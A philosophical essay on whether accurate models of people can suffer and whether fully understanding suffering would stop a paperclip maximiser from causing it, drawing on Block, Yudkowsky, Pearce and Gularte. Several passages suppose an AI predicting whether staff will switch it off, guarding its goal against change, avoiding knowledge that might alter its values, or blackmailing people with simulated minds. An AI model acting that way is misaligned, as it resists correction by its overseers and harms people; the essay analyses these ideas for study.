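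The sequence starts with a whole number written using powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written using powers of 3, every 3 becomes a 4, 1 is subtracted again, and so on. The number 3 is 2 + 1, which becomes 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 gives 3 again, so the whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The number 4 is 2², which becomes 3³, or 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. The next terms are 41, 60 and 83, and the sequence keeps climbing for an extremely long time.

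Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. The one that starts 4, 26, 41 does so after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. A program that computed every term and printed the last one would print 0, but so would a program that ignored its input and printed 0 immediately. Nothing in the second program corresponds to 26 or 41. Similarly, a predictor might get a being's behaviour right although nothing in it corresponds to the being's pain.

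The example shows that two systems can produce the same outputs while working differently. It doesn't show that there is a shortcut for predicting people. The short program works because every starting number leads to the same result, whereas people respond differently to different things.

Some predictions about people don't require a model of their nervous systems. For example, anyone can predict that a patient will pull away if a surgeon cuts her without an anaesthetic. Predicting what she will say about the operation a year later is harder, and may require a model of what hurt, what she noticed and what she remembers.

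Even a functionalist can deny that a good predictor must be functionally the same as its target. As the philosopher Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, functionalists define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, not just by inputs and outputs. According to functionalism, an organism could therefore behave as if it had a mind without having one.

### A table of every conversation

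In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations. It stores every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. After the person's second sentence, it looks for conversations that match everything so far. Block thought that this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". He was writing about intelligence, but the machine could also describe a toothache convincingly just by looking up text.

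Nobody could build a lookup table with a reply for every possible conversation. If each of 100 exchanges allows 1,000 options, the table needs 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, entries. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, where a Planck length is far smaller than any particle. Even with one entry per cubic Planck length, the table would be about 5 × 10¹¹⁴ times too big to fit.

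A thousand options is also a low estimate. Block considers an objection based on there being 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences. McDermott allows longer messages and gets about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ positions for roughly 50 exchanges.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. An optimiser, however, can only use a shortcut that fits in its memory. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine isn't an example of the same behaviour with different workings, though the two Goodstein programs still are.

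Simulating the speaker takes far less memory than storing the table. Each extra exchange makes the table 1,000 times bigger, whereas a simulation only has to run a little longer. Block makes this point about an imagined computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body. If it can simulate the person for an hour, it may be able to do so for a decade with the same equipment, by continuing to solve the same equations. When memory is limited, there is therefore good reason for a predictor to copy some of the workings of whatever it predicts.

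Someone also has to fill in the table, and McDermott points out that if actors worked out the replies, the table would be a recording of the actors' mental states. Likewise, if engineers produced each entry in a table of a tortured prisoner's responses by running a simulation of him that had feelings, the suffering would happen while they were building the table.

McDermott also argues that a program could produce the table automatically from an ordinary computational model of a mind. He thinks anyone who attributes mental states to the original model should attribute them to the table too. A functionalist about pain can reject this conclusion, because the conversion might remove the states that made the original count as being in pain. Replacing the long Goodstein program with one that prints 0 likewise removes the intermediate values 26 and 41.

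### Whether a functional copy would feel

Suppose an optimiser simulates a man's brain neuron by neuron, so that every state of his brain has a counterpart with matching causes and effects. Functionalists would say the simulation suffers if he does.

Kawoomba's appeal to zombies doesn't establish that an accurate model of a suffering being would itself suffer, because a computer simulation, unlike a zombie, is not physically identical to a conscious being. Identity theorists, who think that pain is a particular kind of brain state, can consistently hold that every physical duplicate of a man in pain would be in pain, but that a computer simulating him would feel nothing.

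The philosopher John Searle, who thought that minds depend on the biology of brains, wrote in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched. Functionalists can reply that simulating some processes gives the same result as the original. A computer simulating a pocket calculator that multiplies 7 by 8 still gets 56. Searle's example therefore supports his view only if pain is more like rain than like multiplication, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

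Yudkowsky's own comparison has the same weakness. In his 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, he recalls that astronomers deduced Neptune's existence by simulating a simplified Uranus from moment to moment. He expects that the most accurate model of a person may also need to be a simulation, one detailed enough to be a person itself. If asked whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reason he does. But the astronomers' simulated Uranus exerted no gravity, however well it matched the real planet's movements.

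Other theories tie experience to physical causal structure without requiring biology. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, experience depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. The parts of an ordinary computer affect one another in much the same way whether it is simulating a brain or a rainstorm, and neurons affect one another differently. If the theory is right, an exact simulation of a man in pain might feel nothing, while a machine with circuits wired like his brain might feel what he feels.

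The best argument on the functionalist side comes from Chalmers, although he isn't a functionalist about what experience is. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour never changes, so she keeps saying she sees bright red. If the chips can't support experience, either her experience fades while she sincerely insists it hasn't, or it vanishes when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. Chalmers finds both outcomes very implausible and concludes that the chips would preserve her experience.

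This argument works only if the chips match the brain in fine detail, and most predictors need far less detail than that. The 21 numbers that predict when a dog will bite might be accurate enough for a veterinary clinic, but hardly anyone would say that the numbers were frightened. Kawoomba's argument needs a single sense of "functionally the same" throughout, but it is easier to believe that good predictors qualify if the sense is loose, and that whatever qualifies can feel if the sense is strict.

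Nobody knows how detailed a model of a suffering being must be before the model itself suffers. Yudkowsky questions whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can be conscious. He also rejects the claim that a simplified model of a person is safe, because the simplified parts still interact and the whole might still feel.

### Characters in a language model

A language model represents people whenever it predicts what they will say. Claude seems to look up a character's feelings from earlier text as needed, which is very different from simulating a brain in continuous distress. A functionalist with a less demanding definition of emotion might still think Claude's "desperate" vector somewhat resembles desperation, because it has some of the same causes and effects.

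Centaur predicts many human choices well without sharing people's limited memory for digits, but it did worse when it had to simulate people without a record of what they had done so far. To fix that, engineers might give it a more human memory and a better way of tracking what people are responding to. Each change would bring it closer to a functional copy.

### Mind crime

Bostrom's term "mind crime" covers harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes his example of an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology, and then destroys them. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations,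 and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. It might also blackmail someone who cares about simulated minds by mistreating them or threatening to.

If accurate models of people can suffer, an AI could cause a great deal of suffering without intending any harm. Yudkowsky points out that finding an accurate model means considering and rejecting many others, so an AI might create trillions of people who die when it rejects the models that contain them. Saving a copy of each person might address the objection to killing them, but it would not address any suffering they experienced while the program ran.

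Planning would make the problem worse. If an agent's model of a being can suffer, testing a harmful option on the model causes suffering even if the agent never carries that option out. Suppose a medical machine tests 1,000 ways of carrying out a painful ten-minute procedure on a detailed model of the patient. If the model feels what the patient would feel, the machine causes about 167 hours of pain to spare her at most ten minutes. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the model feels this pain, the expected amount is 100 minutes.

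### Nonperson predicates

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a test that an AI would apply to a model before running it. In *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015), the test has two possible answers, "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a person. The designer therefore needs only enough of a theory of consciousness to rule out consciousness in some useful cases.

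Suppose an AI has 1,000 candidate models and 10 of them are people. A good test might clear 700 and return "Don't know" for the other 300, including all 10 people. The AI would have to do without 290 harmless models. A test that always returned "Don't know" would be safe, but the AI could never run any of the models. It is hard to clear models that are good enough to predict people, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no test beyond trivial ones. Bogdan Butnaru, another online commenter, points out that running the test must not itself be a mind crime, as it might be if the test ran a program to see whether it behaved like a person.

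A test for persons would also miss some suffering. A model of a frightened pig is definitely not a person, but it might still feel fear. An optimiser that works with animals would need a test for whether a model can feel.

An optimiser that is indifferent to experience has no reason of its own to use either test. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's best model of its human staff predicts whether they will try to switch it off with 95 per cent accuracy, and the best model that passes such a test does so with 90 per cent accuracy. Using the less accurate model would probably mean fewer paperclips, and the maximiser would give no weight to any reduction in simulated suffering. It might avoid models that feel if they took too long to run or if its staff would switch it off for using them, but it would use one whenever that produced more paperclips.

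Caring about suffering might not be enough either. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that aims for the greatest total happiness and takes literally an estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that space colonisation is delayed. If designing robots that can't suffer took a day, it would lose 8.64 × 10¹⁸ potential lives by that estimate, so the AI might decide to send robots that can suffer.

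### Containing an experience and knowing about it

Suppose Kawoomba is right, and a paperclip maximiser's detailed model of a factory worker really is in agony. The maximiser runs the model to find out whether the worker will press the off switch, and gets a single number, 0.9. Its planner, the part that chooses what to do, compares this with the numbers for other plans. It would make the same choice if the 0.9 had come from a formula that felt nothing. The agony is inside the machine, but the planner receives no information about it beyond that number.

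Kawoomba anticipated the objection that the pain belongs only to a part of the machine, and replied that only a part of the human brain produces pain, yet people say that the whole person is in pain. But a person's toothache distracts her from her work and changes her plans for the evening. The pain in the model distracts the simulated worker but does not affect how the planner works.

The planner could inspect the model's internal variables as well as its final forecast. It might find a variable for pain with a value of 8 out of 10, along with everything that raises or lowers it. This would be useful knowledge of how the pain functions, but the planner could read the same value from a model that felt nothing, so it couldn't use the value to determine whether anything in the machine was suffering.

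Whether the planner could also know what the pain is like depends on what such knowledge is. For Lewis, it is the ability to recognise an experience, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. A planner that can run the model at will, and can tell when a real worker is in the same state, arguably has something like the first two abilities. It lacks the third because it wouldn't do what a worker in agony does. If knowing what pain is like instead requires direct awareness of it, only the model has that awareness.

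Engineers could build a planner whose models affected the rest of the system, much as imagining a toothache can make a person wince. But accurate forecasts don't require this, because the planner needs only the model's output.

Knowing about an experience also does not require containing it. A nurse can know that a patient's pain is severe without feeling any, and somebody who broke her wrist last year may remember what it was like although it no longer hurts. So even if every sufficiently accurate predictor of suffering contained suffering, it could still predict accurately without knowing what that suffering was like, or even that it was there.

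## Whether fully understanding suffering would stop an optimiser from causing it

If a paperclip maximiser doesn't know what suffering is like for a model it runs, it will keep running that model as long as it is useful. Pearce thinks a machine that did know would stop.

### Pearce's argument and Yudkowsky's replies

In the 2013 exchange with Yudkowsky, Pearce relied on three premises:

1. A superintelligence is not ignorant of basic features of the world.
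2. What agony is like is a basic feature of the world.
3. Anyone who grasps what agony is like is against it.
4. So a superintelligence is against agony, and won't cause it for the sake of paperclips.

Pearce said that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". He compared the paperclip maximiser to somebody building a perpetual motion machine, who would stop if she understood the second law of thermodynamics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the inventor would stop on learning that she can't have the working machine she wants, whereas learning what agony is like wouldn't give the maximiser any reason to think it can't have its paperclips.

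Pearce also argued that it is irrational to ignore a strong preference just because it belongs to someone else. In his example, Jane would enjoy a hamburger only slightly more than a veggie burger, but a cow would have its throat slit for the hamburger. Science tries to describe the world from no particular point of view, and from that impartial view, Jane's preference doesn't count for more just because it is hers. Pearce concluded that a well-informed Jane would act on the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat slit.

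Yudkowsky agreed that happiness is better than paperclips but denied that this fact would motivate every possible mind. A fact changes what a machine does only if something in the machine responds to it, and he described a machine in which nothing would respond to this one. The machine has no pleasures or pains of its own. It predicts each action's results and takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. To show that such a machine is impossible, Pearce would have to show either that no machine could make these predictions or that a fact about suffering would determine the machine's choices however its designers had built it.

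Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that this machine is ignorant of anything. In his view, knowing something means narrowing down which state the world might be in. If the maximiser learns that a factory worker is in severe pain, it can rule out every possibility in which he isn't. Once it also knows what the pain will make him do and say, nothing about him will surprise it.

A philosopher who accepts Jackson's original view of Mary could object that some possibilities remain, such as the worker's pain feeling different from the way it does. But the worker would behave identically in all of them, so the maximiser could make just as many paperclips without ever ruling any of them out.

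### What it is like to crave paperclips

Yudkowsky then applied Pearce's standard to Pearce himself. If understanding a feeling requires being motivated by it as those who have it are, then Pearce doesn't understand what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser. If he did, he would want to make paperclips above all else.

Earlier in the exchange, Pearce had argued that a craving for paperclips would be less basic than agony. He imagined a person whose brain had been altered to make paperclips seem supremely valuable. Drugs that blocked dopamine and the brain's opioids would end the obsession, he said, and the person would see that paperclips had seemed valuable only because of the pleasure attached to them. In his view, agony needs no such attachment. Pearce doubted that any feeling of value could exist apart from pleasure and pain, but said that if one did, people could add a module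 to their brains to experience it.

This is a fair point about a person with an obsession, but Yudkowsky's machine doesn't make paperclips because they give it pleasure, so there would be nothing for the drugs to block. A thermostat also switches on the heating without enjoying warmth. Pearce's example shows that one kind of mind needs pleasure to pursue a goal, but he would need to show this for every kind.

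Yudkowsky argued that the third premise seems so obvious because people can't see how their own brains turn pain into a motive, so they take the motive to be part of the feeling itself. When they imagine another mind understanding pain, they imagine it reacting as they do. He added that even someone who doubted the details shouldn't confidently reject this kind of account without knowing why happiness feels so compelling.

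### Feeling, wanting and knowing

Another commenter split the disagreement into two questions. One is whether a being can feel anguish without wanting it to stop. The other is whether a being has to feel anguish to know all the facts about those who do. The commenter thought philosophy of mind and computer science should answer these questions, and that neither question depends on whether there are objective moral truths.

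| | Anguish always motivates | Anguish can occur without motivating |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete knowledge requires feeling it** | A fully informed agent has some motive against it | A fully informed agent might feel it and not mind |
| **Complete knowledge doesn't require feeling it** | An agent could know everything and feel nothing | An agent could know everything and feel nothing |

Only the top left cell of the table supports Pearce's argument. He complicated his own case by saying that drugs can produce bliss without desire, or desire without pleasure, because they act on different systems in the brain. If so, a mind could know exactly what bliss is like and, at that moment, want nothing. Yudkowsky answered that the memory of the bliss would make a person want more heroin later. That may be true of people, who learn from pleasure, but engineers could build a machine whose memories don't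 have this effect. Pain may also differ from pleasure in this respect.

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce uses mirror-touch synaesthesia to explain how knowing about suffering would lead to caring about it. People with this condition feel a touch when they see someone else being touched. Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a far more powerful version of this ability. He says it would understand people's feelings better than they do and could not wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel their pain as its own.

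In a comment under Pearce's essay, G. Gordon Worley III objects that Pearce's argument assumes the machine would model others as humans do, by reusing the machinery it uses to model itself. Claude learned about people's emotions before it learned to play an assistant, so at least one existing system seems to have developed differently.

Even a machine that felt other people's pain might not try to relieve it. Someone upset by the sight of a beggar can stop the unpleasant feeling by giving him money or by crossing the road. Similarly, a superintelligence that felt the pain of a factory's workers and hated the feeling could close the factory, but it could also switch off its ability to feel their pain. To close the factory for the right reason, it would have to want the workers' pain to stop as well as its own.

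### Why liking suffering would change it

Gularte (2023) gives the most careful version of Pearce's third premise in *Suffering is bad*. He argues that an idealised version of the Roman emperor Caligula, a sadist who understands exactly how his victims feel and enjoys their suffering, is impossible. In his view, anyone who fully understands that someone else is suffering, and who forms any attitude for or against it, can only be against it.

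Gularte starts with a person's attitude to his own suffering. He treats suffering as a whole experience with a particular degree of emotional unpleasantness, so a bad insult combined with a nice lollipop is a different experience from the insult alone. He also assumes that people who value something would, in some circumstances, feel good about it and want it. A man who never felt any pull towards friendship wouldn't value it, even if he said he did.

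To value something intrinsically is to value it just for what it is. Since suffering is a feeling, we can test whether a man values his suffering intrinsically by asking whether he could feel good about it while having it and attending to how it feels. Gularte calls these the test conditions and thinks nobody can pass the test. Suppose a man's grief is unpleasant to degree 8. If he starts to feel good about it, the good feeling becomes part of his experience and brings its unpleasantness down to, say, 6. He now feels good about an experience of degree 6, because he is no longer having the one of degree 8.

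Disliking the grief doesn't cause the same problem. Gularte thinks that suffering already includes an aversion to itself, at least when the sufferer attends to it, so the dislike adds nothing to the total, which stays at 8.

Gularte says that neutral feelings like indifference would also make the experience less unpleasant overall. But his numerical example uses a ratio of unpleasant to pleasant feeling, such as 3 to 1, and adding a neutral feeling leaves that ratio unchanged. The built-in aversion better supports his claim, because a man who became truly indifferent to his grief would lose that aversion, and the grief would hurt less.

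### Taking on someone else's suffering

Caligula could accept all this about his own suffering and still enjoy everyone else's. Gularte therefore argues that Caligula fully understands another person's suffering only if he represents it with a similar feeling of his own.

Gularte's example uses Job and two of Job's friends from the Bible. Job has bitten into a mealy, overripe apple. Eliphaz vividly remembers what that is like and tells himself, in words, that Job is having an experience of that kind. Bildad imagines Job's own mouthful, as a reader absorbed in a biography might imagine what happened to its subject. Gularte thinks Bildad understands better. Eliphaz knows what the experience is like, but he could have the same thought with only a faint sense that Job is as real as he is.

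Gularte also holds that Bildad must be having the feeling at the time. He imagines Mary returning to her black-and-white room and forgetting how the sky looked, though she would still recognise blue. A sudden vivid memory of the sky would improve her understanding, which suggests that the ability to recognise blue wasn't enough. He says this premise needs the most support, and he makes his conclusion conditional on it.

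If it does hold, the argument about one's own suffering applies to Caligula. Suppose a victim suffers to degree 8 and Caligula reproduces the feeling perfectly. His delight then reduces his own suffering to degree 3, so he no longer represents what the victim feels. He could avoid this by keeping the copy in a sealed-off part of his mind, but Gularte says that only that part would then fully understand the suffering. By this standard, a planner that reads a number from a suffering model doesn't fully understand the suffering either.

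The standard is so demanding that an optimiser could hardly ever use it. Suppose one patient suffers to degree 8 and another to degree 2. A single unified experience can't be unpleasant overall to both degrees, so no mind could fully understand both patients at the same moment. It would have to imagine them in turn and compare them from memory. An optimiser deciding which of a thousand patients to treat first would need a record of how badly each one suffers, and it would choose by consulting that record rather than by feeling their pain.

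### Harm as a means, and agents with no attitude

Gularte explicitly allows that people can value suffering for the sake of something else. An athlete may welcome a miserable training session because it will help her win, even if she is against the misery itself.

Paperclip maximisers, too, cause suffering only as a means or a side effect. If one fully understood its workers' pain, it might come to disvalue that pain for its own sake, but it would still have to weigh the pain against paperclips. Suppose a plan produces 1,000 extra paperclips and 10 hours of agony, and the maximiser treats each hour of agony as being as bad as losing *k* paperclips. It rejects the plan only if *k* is above 100. Gularte's argument implies that *k* is above zero, but doesn't establish how large it is.

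The argument may not even imply that much for a machine. It covers only agents that form some evaluative attitude to the suffering, and Gularte assumes that having such an attitude involves being disposed to feel something. The machine Yudkowsky described feels nothing, so in this sense it doesn't value or disvalue anything, even the paperclips it makes. Since it acts without such attitudes, limits on which attitudes are possible wouldn't stop it from causing suffering.

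### The sadist

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's claim that a Caligula who aimed to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. Gularte can accept this, since a person with perfectly consistent plans may still misrepresent his victims. But Gularte denies that Caligula could see his victims accurately and enjoy what he saw.

Caligula might vividly imagine a prisoner's agony, feel sick, and stop imagining it. An hour later, he could torture the prisoner with only a vague idea of what the prisoner was feeling. Gularte would say that Caligula is not enjoying the prisoner's suffering as it really is. That would be a real discovery about sadism, but the prisoner would suffer just as much.

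Caligula might also enjoy the screams as proof of his power. He would then value the suffering for what it shows about him, which is consistent with the argument. He would need to know only that the prisoner is in agony, and he would learn that from a good functional model.

### The psychopath

A commenter in 2013 offered psychopaths as a counterexample to Pearce, because they can know perfectly well that other people are suffering and not care. Pearce answered that psychopaths have a cognitive deficit. He said that everyone seems to themselves to be the centre of the universe, and that most people partly realise this is an illusion, while psychopaths don't. The commenter accused him of explaining the counterexample away.

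The accusation has some force, because if a lack of concern is enough to show that someone hasn't understood suffering, no psychopath could be a counterexample to Pearce's claim. Pearce also suggests that all of us may be "quasi-sociopaths" by the standards of some future intelligence, which would leave no human who could test the claim.

Gularte's distinction between Eliphaz and Bildad gives a more precise account. Psychopaths presumably dislike their own pain, so they know what pain is like, but they may not represent a particular victim's pain by feeling something themselves. This description fits the offenders with psychopathy fairly well, since their brains responded less to clips of people being hurt until researchers told them to feel with those people.

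Researchers could also ask such offenders to imagine a victim's pain, check how accurately they judged it, and then offer them the chance to give up money to stop the pain. If those who judged it accurately, and reported feeling something like it, still kept the money, the third premise would look doubtful. If they gave the money up, the premise would look more plausible, at least for human beings.

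### Pain that people do not mind

People with pain asymbolia feel something when a pin goes in, but they don't mind it. If knowing what pain is like means knowing that sensation, they know what pain is like and are not against it, so the third premise is false.

Gularte avoids this by distinguishing pain from suffering. He holds that a person suffers only if she minds what she feels, so someone with asymbolia may have pain without suffering. He says the same of people who enjoy certain pains, and prefers to use grief and sadness as his examples. Pearce explained masochism chemically. He said that painful rituals release the body's own opioids, and that a drug blocking these opioids would stop the masochist from enjoying the rituals.

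The simplest theory of why pain is bad is that displeasure is bad because of how it feels. In *The badness of pain*, Bradford (2020) treats asymbolia and enjoyed pain as two central puzzles for this theory. A rival theory, that displeasure is bad only if the person has a certain attitude to it, can handle both puzzles, but Bradford thinks it explains less well why pain is bad.

Defining suffering to include minding it saves the third premise, though this may seem to make the premise trivially true. Gularte denies that the premise is trivial, saying that emotional unpleasantness is a quality everyone knows from experience, while being against something is an attitude that may involve much more, such as beliefs and plans.

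Gularte's definition creates a problem when the argument is about machines. A person who has always had asymbolia could read every book on pain and still not mind being pricked with a pin, because she lacks whatever makes other people mind it. A machine that minds nothing is in a similar position. To understand suffering in Gularte's sense, it would first have to become able to mind things, which would change how it works as well as what it knows. If it then started to care about its workers, the new ability would be much of the reason.

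### From knowing that agony is bad to preventing it

A machine might also work out that agony is bad and do nothing about it. Lee argues in *Metaethical Experientialism* that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. Someone with a purely functional concept of pain, who could refer to it without knowing how it feels, arguably isn't in that position. If Lee is right, the paperclip maximiser lacks both the feeling of extreme pain and the knowledge that it is bad.

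As support, Lee describes a person whose pain hurts as much as anyone's, but who concludes from how it feels that pain is good. Even philosophers who think a perfectly rational person could approve of killing for fun tend to think this person has made a mistake in reasoning. Lee's explanation is that the person's own experience shows the conclusion is false.

An indifferent machine needn't make this mistake. It could believe that agony is bad and disregard that belief, as it would any other fact that doesn't affect the number of paperclips. Lee takes no position on whether the badness of pain gives anyone a reason to prevent it, so his argument doesn't rule out such a machine. In the 2013 discussion, one commenter compared it to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, since the words don't change the rock's path.

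Delon's *Strangers to ourselves* draws on Nietzsche to question whether suffering is bad in itself, by undermining the attitudes that make people think it is. If the argument succeeds, there is no such fact for a superintelligence to discover. Lee considers a related challenge, that people believe pain is bad only because the belief helped their ancestors survive. He replies that this kind of argument works only if it is conceivable that pain might not have been bad, and that nobody who knows what burning a hand feels like can conceive of that same feeling being harmless to the person who has it.

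Neither view determines what a machine would do. Even if Delon is right, people can still hate suffering and build machines that reduce it, and even if Lee is right, a machine can know that suffering is bad and keep causing it.

### How much depends on the word "understand"

As another commenter pointed out, some of this disagreement is about the word "understand". Yudkowsky takes understanding suffering to mean being able to model and predict it. Pearce thinks it also requires knowing what the suffering is like, and he said that someone who has only a formal model of a bat's sonar doesn't understand the bat's mind. Both are ordinary uses of the word, and both men could accept that a paperclip maximiser might predict everything people do when they suffer without ever having felt anything and without caring.

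Pearce accepts something very close to this. He writes that an insentient robot "can't know or care" what it does to feeling beings, and he calls a robot programmed to fill the world with misery at least a notional risk. He denies only that it would be a "full-spectrum superintelligence", his term for a mind that understands feelings as well as it understands physics. But a robot that doesn't meet this definition could still kill people.

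Whatever words they used, Pearce and Yudkowsky would still disagree about what would happen if a paperclip maximiser started to feel. Pearce called this an "earth-shattering revelation" and could not see how the machine's goal would survive it. Yudkowsky thought the goal would survive unless the machine's design let feelings influence its choices. An engineer could in principle test this by adding a capacity for pain to a machine and seeing whether it made fewer paperclips, but she would need a way to tell that she had added pain and not just another variable.

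### Whether an optimiser would seek this understanding

Even if Pearce is right that any machine that knew what agony is like would refuse to cause it, the paperclip maximiser would still have to acquire that knowledge. No agent could learn everything, and Petersen notes that an agent's goals help determine which truths it looks for. For example, a machine that expects stronger, lighter materials to yield more paperclips will study materials science.

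Several people made this point to Pearce. One asked what intelligence has to do with knowing things that are irrelevant to one's values, and compared the maximiser to an engineer who designs microchips. She could learn about analytic cubism, and might if somebody paid her, but it wouldn't help her design chips. Pearce replied that a machine ignorant of a fundamental feature of the world isn't superintelligent, but withholding that label doesn't give the machine a reason to learn about the feature.

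The maximiser has a reason to predict people, but a good functional model already lets it do that. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal will try to stop that goal from changing, because its future self is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it. A paperclip maximiser that suspected Pearce was right would therefore have a reason to avoid feeling its workers' agony, because the experience could change its goal.

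Suppose that the maximiser expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips. Feeling what people feel would improve its predictions enough to raise output by 1 per cent, but there is a probability *p* that it would also make the machine care about people and halve its output. It can then expect

1,010,000(1 − *p*/2)

paperclips, which is more than 1,000,000 only when *p* is below about 0.02. The more confident the machine is that Pearce is right, the less it wants to find out.

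An optimiser might learn what suffering feels like by accident. Pearce imagined this happening to an unfeeling machine that becomes conscious while dealing with people, and a machine that didn't foresee the change couldn't guard against it. But the feeling would have to influence the machine's choices to stop it from causing suffering, and a model of suffering that only outputs forecasts wouldn't produce such a feeling.

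A maximiser would treat what people say about happiness as evidence about how they will behave. One could argue that a rational machine would also try pleasure and pain for itself, because billions of people insist that little else matters. People might try a new sensation if every visiting alien recommended it, but they would do so because they already want good experiences, which the maximiser does not.

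Petersen thinks a better argument starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. "Maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether something is still a paperclip if nobody is left to use it. Engineers can't settle every such question beforehand, so the machine will have to learn part of its final goal. But it seems to need a standard for judging whether it has learned correctly, and that standard would then be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the machine can try to make all its beliefs and goals fit together, with all of them open to revision, and he thinks ethical considerations can enter during this process.

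A machine that reasoned like this would be more open to change than the one Yudkowsky described. It might decide that paperclips are pointless without people to use them, and spare the people. But it could reach this conclusion from how people use paperclips, without knowing how anyone feels. It would investigate what suffering is like only if it regarded the answer as relevant to its goal.

An optimiser whose goal is people's welfare already models their experiences, since it needs to know how bad each kind of suffering is. If it found that reports and measurements left something out, it might seek the kind of understanding Pearce describes. But it would do so because it already cared about suffering, whereas Pearce's argument requires the understanding to come before the caring.
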